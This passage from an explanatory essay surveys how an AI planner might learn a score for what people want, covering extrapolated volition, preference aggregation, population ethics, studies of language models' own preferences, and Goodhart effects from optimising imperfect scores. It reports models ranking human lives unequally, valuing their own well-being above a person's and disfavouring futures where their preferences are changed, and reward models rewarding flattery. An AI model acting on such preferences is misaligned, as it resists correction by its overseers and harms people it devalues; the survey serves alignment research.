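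Yudkowsky described three ways in which the result can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she will be annoyed whether or not she gets the banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She would readily agree with the result at short distance but find it incomprehensible at long distance.

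He wanted the system to be more cautious about recommendations than about warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with it. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely.

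The proposal therefore doesn't assume that people would agree about everything. Yudkowsky also meant it only as a starting procedure, for working out what people's extrapolated selves would want to replace it with. That gives the designers a way to correct some of their mistakes, provided the first procedure is good enough to detect them.

### Could an ideal self give advice?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that the philosophers' version is unworkable. A post co-written by crazy88, a user of the forum LessWrong, sets out Sobel's four objections and discusses whether they also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. The first is that a person's outlook changes, so she has many ideal selves, one for each moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh them against each other.

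Sobel also claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may leave someone unable to experience another without bias. For instance, nobody can compare all her possible first kisses by experiencing them, because only one can be first. The most plausible remedy he could find was amnesia, in which the ideal self lives a life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the ideal self insane. His last objection is that an ideal self, used to a far richer existence, might conclude that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. Sobel thinks that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

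Rosati raises related objections. One is that an ideal self's advice may not matter to the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal self has the empathy to understand how much this hurts them and advises her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, the advice may matter no more to her than a chocolate lover's order matters to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati also doubts that an ideal self is possible. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity, it would need a personality so changeable that it had no settled point of view from which to prefer either.

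Defenders have several replies to Rosati. Norlin points out that her arguments work only against an adviser who knows everything about the options, and a theory could instead use one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. This reply seems to work, but it makes a unique answer harder to find, because a person could learn many different things within her limits and might want something different depending on what she learned. Rosati also argues that people may hold ideals at odds with their current motives. Beaulieu answers this in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting those ideals among the motives.

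The post co-written by crazy88 replies that Yudkowsky's procedure only has to help a system find out what is good for someone, not define it, and that a few errors may be tolerable. The post suggests simulating versions of a person from different times in her life, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain as a parliament. This gives a way to combine conflicting advice without amnesia. But no member would have lived every life, and most members of a randomly chosen parliament might be insane. The choice of members could also determine the outcome of votes on ordinary questions. A parliament with five versions from before she became a mother and four from after might vote for her career, while one with the numbers reversed might vote for her family.

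The post leaves the "better off dead" objection unanswered, but there is a possible answer. People tend to judge their situation against what they are used to, and they feel losses more strongly than gains. An ideal self that kept this habit would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. A procedure could avoid that mistake by removing the habit and giving the ideal self an accurate model of how the ordinary person experiences her life. This seems right, but the designers have to decide that the habit is a mistake and not part of what she values.

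David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise desires. Changing a watch's battery makes it more reliable because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If desires create value, he argued, there is no independent value for improved desires to track. Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the independent facts are about what each option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best cleans her palate between flavours to taste each one accurately, without assuming beforehand that one is best. A desire based on false information is likewise for something that doesn't exist. Despite his earlier objections, Sobel still considers informed desires the most plausible account of well-being. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* also gives this kind of account a qualified defence. Sobel's answer is a good reason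 to correct factual errors, but it helps less in choosing between two people's responses to the same facts, or between two responses that one person might have had.

### The order of reflection

A person may respond differently to the same arguments depending on which she hears first. Suppose she first reads that suffering matters equally no matter who feels it, and she accepts this. When she later reads an argument that she has special duties to her family, she dismisses it as bias. If she had read about family duties first, she might have accepted those and dismissed the other argument as cold abstraction. Both versions of her know both arguments, and each thinks the other is mistaken.

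Averaging over many orders gives an answer, but somebody has to choose which orders to include and how much weight each gets. Asking which procedure she would want runs into the same problem, because different procedures may each produce a self who endorses that procedure. Yudkowsky himself raised this possibility and left open whether different starting points would lead to the same result.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the view that people should value what their idealised selves would value. This had been something like his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide a privileged standard unless some strong factual assumptions hold. He groups the difficulties under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Even without such a standard, people can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can still choose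 to trust one hypothetical adviser more than another. But he thinks that at some point they have to decide what to become, because waiting to discover it won't settle the matter.

### Building a score by open rules

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about behaviour, accepts that there may be no single correct score and proposes to construct an adequate one. His 2019 research agenda starts with what he calls partial preferences, the comparisons people make in their own mental models. If a woman imagines walking home through a dark alley or along a lit street and feels that the alley would be worse, she has a partial preference about those two walks, not a ranking of whole futures. The system would learn about situations she hasn't considered by asking her hypothetical questions, kept short because a long discussion might change her views.

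The system then gives each partial preference a weight, adjusts the weights using her preferences about her own preferences, and combines the weighted preferences into one score. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Armstrong explicitly assumes that these mental comparisons count as preferences.

The rules for combining them can decide the result. Suppose a woman is considering a job near her father, a prestigious job abroad and a job in a city between the two. These are invented scores for how well each job serves her two main concerns:

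| Job | Family | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Near her father | 10 | 0 |
| Abroad | 0 | 10 |
| City in between | 4 | 4 |

She feels slightly more drawn to prestige than to family, so the system gives prestige a weight of 1.2 and family a weight of 1. If it adds up the weighted scores, the job abroad wins with 12, against 10 for the job near her father and 8.8 for the city job. But she also wishes she cared less about prestige. If the system halves the prestige weight to 0.6, the job near her father wins with 10, against 6.4 for the city job and 6 for the job abroad. If it instead judges each job by the concern it serves worst, the city job wins with either prestige weight, because each of the other jobs scores 0 on one concern.

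There are reasons to favor each of the three rules, and more facts about her wouldn't show which is right. The advantage of Armstrong's approach is that people can see the rules and argue about them before a planner uses the score. When a machine carries out the extrapolation, similar choices may be hidden in the details of the procedure. But the choices matter just as much in Armstrong's approach, and people who prefer different rules will end up with different scores.

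### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Some critics think the search for ideal desires wrongly treats preferences as basic. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. For example, someone who finds out that a friend cheated in an exam may consider whether reporting him would be honest, disloyal or cruel before preferring one course. An AI system that records only her final preference does not learn what those concepts mean. It therefore has little basis for predicting what she would prefer if the cheat were a stranger, to whom she owes no loyalty.

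Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating expected utility maximisation as the standard of rational action. They argue that a rational agent doesn't need one consistent ranking of everything, and that the theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable, so a perfectly consistent sadist would count as rational. They consider learned scores suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. They think a broader system should follow standards that fit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

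This makes the student's undecided career choice much easier to handle. A good careers adviser can explain both options and leave the decision to her, without scoring her whole future. The proposal is less complete for a planner with wide powers. Several plans may meet every agreed standard and still have very different consequences, so the planner needs a way to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind many systems with separate roles instead of one system acting for humanity, and their proposal is stronger if AI develops that way.

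### Many people at once

Combining everyone's wishes raises further problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley thinks this result may not apply to AI systems, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. But a system that does compare them needs to set how much a strong wish counts relative to a mild one. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a mild, muddled wish of 60 per cent. The 60 per cent would win by 60 to 50 if a strong wish counted five times as much as a mild one, but lose by 70 to 60 if it counted seven times as much.

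Eckersley considers a different difficulty more serious, because it remains even if everybody's well-being is known exactly. It comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several principles most people find attractive can't all be true. A simple version of the proof compares four populations:

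1. World A has a million people, all with a very high well-being of 100.
2. World B raises those people to 101 and adds a billion others whose lives are barely worth living, at 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so B is at least as good as A.
3. World C has the same number of people as B, all at 2. It is perfectly equal and has a higher total, so it is at least as good as B.
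4. World D has the same number of people as C, all at 3. Everyone is better off, so D is better than C.

It follows that D is better than A. But most people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If A is such a population, then A is at least as good as D, which contradicts the conclusion that D is better.

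Eckersley argues that learning the score from people doesn't remove the contradiction, because their answers to successive comparisons will contain it. A parliament of moral theories has the same problem, since its votes must still produce a ranking. He recommends that a system treat some of these comparisons as undecided, and proves that at least two must be. If the system left only the comparison of A and D undecided, the other three would still imply that D is better.

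A planner that can't rank two options could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better plan. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Other philosophers reply that we should reject one of the principles. Michael Huemer, for example, accepts that a large enough population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The theorem shows that any score will conflict with a conviction many people hold, but a correct score may still exist, because a view like Huemer's gives a consistent ranking. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one side of an unsettled dispute into a powerful system.

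### Three kinds of hopelessness

People who call the search for an ideal score hopeless may mean that no unique answer exists, that one exists but nobody can infer it, or that a system could infer it but nobody could check the result.

Several findings suggest that there is no unique ideal set of desires. People's preferences contain gaps and unresolved cycles, and what people end up wanting can depend on the order in which they reflect on things. Rosati also argues that an ideal adviser is impossible. The population theorem supports the same conclusion only if people have no good reason to give up one of its principles instead of another. If there is no unique answer, more data can't find it. Some researchers reply that a true score must exist in a thin sense, because one could in principle rank every possible course of action and find a score that fits the ranking. The mathematics is correct,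 but the ranking requires a standard, and the dispute is about whether there is only one.

The theorem about behaviour, by contrast, concerns inference, and it would hold even if every person had a definite score. An argument from evolution also concerns inference. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the claim that natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth. If moral truth doesn't depend on human attitudes, a system could know everything about those attitudes and still be unable to learn moral truth. Dale and Saad stress that such arguments are very controversial. They also distinguish the claim that our values are wrong beyond repair from the milder claim that they are close to the truth but not exactly right. Philosophers who think that moral facts depend on human attitudes avoid the argument about independent truth, but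 they need to say which attitudes count.

Answers about ideal desires are hard to check because of what Yudkowsky calls distance. Someone can check a system's claim that the diamond is in the other box by opening it, but she can't tell whether a prediction that she would give up music after a thousand years of reflection is correct. Sobel's ideal self that recommends death poses the same problem, since a faulty procedure might produce the same recommendation. People would therefore have little reason to let a planner act on such an answer, even if it were correct.

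Some people do expect reflection to make desires converge. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that our idea of a reason for acting presupposes that fully rational people would come to want the same things. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that everyone would accept a single moral theory, but he hopes people would agree on enough to guide an AI. He points to the moral progress of the last few thousand years, including the rejection of slavery. That history is encouraging, though people who live after a change in values tend to see it as progress whichever way it went. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people across cultures organise their values around a small set of shared concerns, such as security, achievement and benevolence. This suggests that people's extrapolated wishes would rule out many of the same terrible outcomes. It doesn't show that people would agree on how much security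 to give up for achievement, which a planner's score also has to settle.

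## How well do current AI systems judge what people want?

Language models are trained on far more text about what people want than any designer could write down, so a developer who needs a desirability score might ask one which outcomes are better. The answer depends on whether the model is asked which outcome it would choose or which one people would choose. The reward model used to train it also produces a score, which may match neither answer. For example, a chatbot might choose a world with less alcohol and still correctly predict that wedding guests want wine, while its reward model gave higher scores to cautious replies.

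### Which outcomes models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied language models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. Each model had to answer A or B and saw each pair in both orders.

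They then fitted scores to the choices. Their method resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that each outcome's score is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

probability that *x* beats *y* = Φ((μ of *x* − μ of *y*) / √(σ² of *x* + σ² of *y*))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the mean for *x* is 1 higher than the mean for *y*, and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

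Larger models chose more decisively and contradicted themselves less. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A single set of scores also predicted choices more accurately in these models than in small ones. The larger a model was, the closer its score for a gamble came to the average score of the possible results. When the models could answer freely, for instance by naming one painting to save from a museum fire, the largest picked the option they scored highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

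These tests measure whether a model agrees with itself, and a model that ranked every outcome backwards would pass them just as easily. Some of the fitted scores were indeed far from what most people would accept. To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each and fitted a curve:

score of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also scored its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

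Such an exchange rate can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose that saving one Japanese life scores 0.46 more than saving one American life. With variances that add up to 1, the model would choose the Japanese life 68 per cent of the time. If *a* is 1 for both countries, saving 1.6 American lives scores the same as saving one Japanese life, but if *a* is 0.2, the number is ten. A model whose scores rise little with the number of lives saved will therefore show extreme exchange rates even if it only mildly favours one country. That would still be a serious fault in a planner's score, but it is a different fault from placing a very low value on American lives.

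Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, which would be worrying in a system that people need to correct. But they also tended to give lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, as most people would want. Larger models also gave scores more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, agreement between several models is weak evidence that any of them is correct.

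Mazeika and colleagues adjusted a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. But no real citizens took part, so the new scores can reflect what people want only as well as the simulation does.

### What happens when the question changes

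The ranking of nationalities came from questions that forced a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of the same countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The output was "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries reappeared.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. The model may have learned to profess equality while still favouring some countries, or the ranking may show only how it breaks ties. A planner that used the ranking only to break ties would save the same number of people whichever country it favoured, but one that followed a ten-to-one exchange rate would let nine Americans die to save one Japanese person. The neutral answers make such an exchange rate harder to believe, but Khan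 and colleagues have not refuted it, because they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates.

Many other models also avoid choosing when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "it depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. In concrete scenarios, Llama models still mostly picked a side, while versions of a small Mistral model almost never did. A planner can't get a score from "it depends", though that may well be the better answer.

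The order and format of the options affect models' answers too. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers can largely cancel an order effect by asking each question with the options in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did. A model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent, which can hide a real preference but can't create a false one. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which tests how far models agree with utilitarian statements, similarly averages ratings from a normal and a reversed 1-to-7 scale. Suppose a model's real answer is 3, but it tends to pick a number one too high. On the normal scale it answers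 4. On the reversed scale its real answer would be 5, so it picks 6, which converts back to 2. Averaging 4 and 2 gives the real answer, 3.

This correction doesn't help when a new wording changes how the model interprets the question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. It tested four OpenAI models on four versions of the question, 100 times for each combination. One version asked "Should I pull the lever?" and another asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Changing the wording shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. Some of this may be reasonable, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do, and models are more likely to refuse when a user asks for advice. But a developer who turns the answers into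 a score has to choose a wording, and that choice could reverse the result.

### Whether the scores guide behaviour

A model's choices may be stable and still have little influence on what it does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, using choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, so the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found in models from 2024 also appears in newer ones.

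Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. That outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

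The judges could detect differences in effort. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to do well, the entries won 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached. A promised outcome could therefore affect the quality of the writing, but the models' own rankings had no such effect.

This is good evidence against treating the fitted scores as hidden goals that a model pursues whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about a model used to choose between plans, because that task is much more like answering the original questions than like writing an essay. Also, in three of the four subjects, every outcome involved saving lives, so even the low-ranked outcomes were good.

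### Predicting other people's preferences

A model's own choices wouldn't matter much if it could reliably predict other people's. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking models to answer the survey questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatically improved prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, which still left one country's answers a better guide to another's than the models were. Part of the gap may arise because a national figure averages over many people, while a model gives a single answer.

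Newer models still make errors of this kind. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared predictions from four models, including GPT-5, with a survey of behavioural norms in about 90 societies. Every model predicted less variation between societies than the survey found. Asking in a language other than English sometimes increased the predicted differences but did not consistently make them more accurate. Most respondents were students, so the researchers also asked the models about students specifically, and the predictions still varied too little.

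When the prompt named no society, each model's answers closely resembled its own portrayal of the United States. The models placed the United States well away from the average society, so the resemblance wasn't because they considered Americans typical. A developer's home country may matter less than one would expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) asked Chinese models moral survey questions in English and Chinese, sometimes telling them that they were Chinese or American, and concluded that American values persist in them.

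Errors like these could affect a planner that serves people in many countries. Suppose people in one society rate a loud weeknight party 2 out of 10, and people in another rate it 8. A model that predicts 4 and 6 ranks the two societies correctly, but it may recommend the party in the first society because it underestimates how much the neighbours would mind.

Models also have difficulty judging how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Some AI agents read a description of what someone likes, ask a language model how much that person would pay for various things, and fit a score to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single score could fit such answers. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a coat and £20 for a hat, it should also estimate that they would pay £10 to exchange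 the hat for the coat. They found that the models' answers were too inconsistent in this way for one score to summarise them faithfully.

This is compatible with the 94.4 per cent that Zhou and Ackerman report. They asked models for their own choices and required only that the scores predict which of two outcomes a model picks. Ford and colleagues asked about another person and compared amounts. A planner that weighs risks needs the amounts, so the inconsistency matters more to it than an occasional cycle would.

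All these studies tested finished language models, so they don't measure how accurate reward models are. One commenter in an online debate about GPT-4 argued that a reward model should contain all of a language model's knowledge, because developers usually build it from one. It may well, but its training determines which part of that knowledge affects the score. The critic that learned to reward flattery, for example, did so despite having access to the truth.

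### Did language models make values easier to specify?

Matthew Barnett (2023) opened that debate with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4, released that year, should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. He separated specifying human values from understanding them. A system could understand what people want but lie about it or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to designers. Specifying values means having a function that designers can consult about any outcome and connect to a planner. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 came close to providing one. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good, he said, and usually get an answer about as sensible as an average person's, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared whether outcomes were good.

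Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI have often said that the difficulty is making an AI care about human values. Yudkowsky said that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what a person would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because designers have to get something complex into the system's preferences, and a system that can predict those wishes does not necessarily prefer to fulfill them.

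Earlier writings by Yudkowsky and Soares support part of each side's account. In an essay on wishes, Yudkowsky described someone who wants his mother out of a burning building but asks only for her to be further from its centre, which leaves out her health and much else. In a 2017 talk, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. He had also written that extracting preferences safely from a model of a person "would be no easy task". Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* treats the main problem as one of communication, since no set of training examples can fully convey a category like "good".

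Soares had already warned in his paper on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them. Bensinger makes the same point in his essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care." Barnett answers that the genie does care about the function its makers gave it, and causes harm because that function is wrong. He is right that MIRI's researchers treated writing down the function as a hard problem in its own right, though his critics are also right that those researchers never expected a superintelligent system to misunderstand people.

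MIRI's researchers also had a more demanding function in mind than the one Barnett describes. In a definition he quotes, the function takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's value. GPT-4 took descriptions in words, so a planner that used it would still have to translate its world model into human terms. Barnett acknowledged that the judgements came in text and expected later models to handle images too. Handling images would reduce the need for translation but not remove it.

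One critic objected that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody would think this had made powerful AI safe. Defenders of Barnett's view replied that a stranger lacks the context and couldn't keep up with thousands of decisions, while a language model could follow the system's reasoning and judge every step. A language model would be more convenient, but the objection is also about quality, because a stranger's ordinary good sense might not be enough to judge plans that a much more capable system had devised.

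For the same reason, critics argued that a score has to stay accurate when a planner searches for whatever scores highest, and that answering moral questions doesn't test this. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand judgement far better than a human's. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's own minimum standard for success was an AI that doesn't kill everyone, not one with perfect values. That is a fair reply to anyone who insists on an ideal score, but it doesn't show that a score as good as an average person's would meet even this minimum. Nobody has tested an average person's judgement against a planner that searches for its mistakes.

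### Knowing and caring

Participants in the debate disagreed about how to tell whether a model only predicts what people want or also wants it. One asked what evidence about a model's inner workings could justify the confident claim that GPT-4 merely predicts. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences and their developers' limits, but not robustly. He would be more optimistic if developers could build models that users can't talk into breaking their rules, without separate filters to catch bad requests and answers.

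A better world model makes "what people value" easier to specify as a goal, but it also makes other goals easier to specify, so training may be no more likely to make a system care about what people value. Suppose that in a weak world model it takes 60 bits to specify "what people value" and 50 bits to specify "what people will approve of", and that a better model reduces these to 30 and 20. If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a goal, the approval goal remains about a thousand times (2^10) as likely, provided both goals fit the training data equally well. The ratio depends on the difference between the two lengths, which nobody has measured for real systems.

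### Outcomes that people haven't judged

The fears that Barnett describes look exaggerated for familiar outcomes. Language models fill in unstated details, such as that a rescued mother should also be unharmed, so nobody has to write them down. Their remaining errors concern other cultures and how much things matter to a person, and researchers can measure these errors by asking people.

Researchers often have nothing to compare a model's answer with when an outcome is extreme. They can't survey people who have lived through a permanent global dictatorship run by machines, and people who imagine one may overlook what would matter most. The trolley problem is a poor substitute because, although few people have faced one, models' training data includes decades of philosophers' writing about it.

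*Magical Categories* retells a story, possibly untrue, about a network trained to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on different days from those without, and the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. The essay argues more generally that success in training gives no statistical guarantee once conditions change. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that image recognisers can be reliable enough for practical use outside their training conditions, although carefully altered pictures still fool them. It suggests that AI systems with unfamiliar motivations might be reliable in the same way, but calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in systems smarter than people.

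As with people, forced choices also show very little about how bad a model considers an extreme outcome, because the model will almost always choose an ordinary day over a disaster. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles, which can show how much worse the model considers the disaster. But they used the gambles to check whether each model's scores were internally consistent, not whether the scores matched people's judgements.

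## What goes wrong when a nearly right score is maximised?

An outcome can have a high learned score because it is good or because the score overrates it. A planner that looks for the highest score favours both kinds of outcome, so the plan it chooses usually turns out worse than its score suggested. In this Goodhart effect, the learned score and the true score stop agreeing once a system optimises the learned one. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is usually summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If a school rewards teachers for their pupils' test results, the results may improve much more than the education does.

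### How a search finds the errors

Suppose every outcome's learned score is its true score plus an error. The true scores and the errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected true score of an outcome is then

expected true score = learned score × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

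The two variances are equal here, so an outcome that scores 4 has an expected true score of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the outcome's expected true score would be 0.8.

A wider search widens the gap between the learned score and the true score. The best-scoring of 1,000 random outcomes has a learned score of about 4.6 and a true score of about 2.3. With a million outcomes, these rise to 6.9 and 3.4. A planner using the true scores could have found outcomes with true scores of 3.2 and 4.9. Using the learned score therefore leads to considerably worse choices, but a wider search still improves the true score of the chosen outcome.

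This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The Cauchy distribution is a standard example. In its basic form, half of the errors lie between −1 and 1, but about 3 per cent are above 10. If the true scores still follow a bell curve, the expected true scores are:

| Learned score | Expected true score, normal errors | Expected true score, Cauchy errors |
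|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

An outcome could have a learned score of 10 because its true score is 5 and its error is 5, or because it is ordinary and its error is 10. With Cauchy errors, the second explanation is far more likely, because only about one outcome in 3.5 million has a true score above 5. Almost every outcome with a very high learned score is therefore an ordinary one with a large positive error. As the planner searches harder, the learned score of the outcome it picks keeps rising, but the expected true score of that outcome falls back towards 0, the average for all outcomes.

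Developers often penalise a chatbot during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Thomas Kwa and colleagues argued in 2024 that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed.

An average outcome may be harmless, in which case the search has only wasted effort. The result is worse if large errors tend to occur on bad outcomes. A score learned from everyday life might be least accurate for outcomes very unlike it, which could include most disasters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true scores, and finds that the relationship between them can matter a great deal. It also concludes that the tail of the learned score's distribution seems to determine whether the Goodhart effect appears, and calls for measuring such tails in real applications. Without those measurements,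 nobody can say which column of the table better describes a particular system.

### Leaving something out

A learned score may also omit something people care about. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out just one part of human values could lead to a future that people would consider almost worthless. In his best-known example, a system that had learned everything else people value, but not that repetition bores them, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated over and over.

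*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of claim mathematically. In the model, the world has several attributes that people value, and the learned score includes only some of them. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true score is the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers include only those two in the learned score.

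Suppose the site starts with the values in the first row of this table, which are invented, and no attribute can fall below 0. As the system optimises the learned score, it could pass through the following stages:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
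| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps, because revenue is low and raising it costs little. The true score reaches its maximum of 20 and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. The last step adds only 0.14 to the learned score but lowers the true score by almost 2. Someone who checked the system early would see both scores rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the learned score ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes. This would increase the learned score, so the optimisation could not yet have settled.

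This theorem assumes that more of any included attribute always raises the learned score, that all the attributes draw on a shared limit, and that the system keeps optimising until it can't improve the score further. The theorem doesn't prove that the final state is bad. If people barely cared about diversity or well-being, driving both to zero might be right.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the true score falls below any given level. Any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad (formally, a certain set of states must be compact), and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for any method of optimisation and any choice of attributes that leaves at least one out.

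Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum of an omitted attribute may not be low enough to do much harm. If the website had started with 3 of everything and room to spare, maximising revenue and engagement would have raised its true score from 12 to 14.1. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true score that has a lower limit. Compressing the website's true scores into the range from 0 to 1, without changing their order, would leave the same states best and worst, but the theorem would no longer apply.

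Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, under which maximising an incomplete score still leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing. The condition is that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The website meets this condition, because it starts with a true score of 18 and no state with zero well-being can score more than 17.3. Actual Balance is a more convincing assumption than compactness, since most people would reject any future without friendship, for example, whatever else it offered. But the result still describes only where the optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins.

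Neth also points out that a score can be wrong without leaving anything out. It might include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or it might measure something that is only correlated with what people want.

### One wrong score can be enough

Developers would presumably test a learned score before giving it to a powerful planner. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what could pass such a test. In their model, developers can guarantee that the learned score is close to the true score in some specified way, and then deploy the system to optimise the world.

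Their definition of an optimiser covers many methods of search. An optimiser starts with a probability for every outcome, a score to pursue and a number *k* for its power, and it produces a new set of probabilities. When *k* is 0, nothing changes. As *k* increases, the expected learned score never falls, and the probability shifts towards outcomes whose learned scores are close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, where *p*(*x*) is the starting probability of outcome *x* and *g*(*x*) is its learned score:

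new probability of *x* = *p*(*x*) e^(*k* *g*(*x*)) / Σ over all outcomes *y* of *p*(*y*) e^(*k* *g*(*y*))

Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with a railway junction where two trains are approaching two switches. People would most like both trains to go straight on. A turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The system has learned the right score for three of the four settings:

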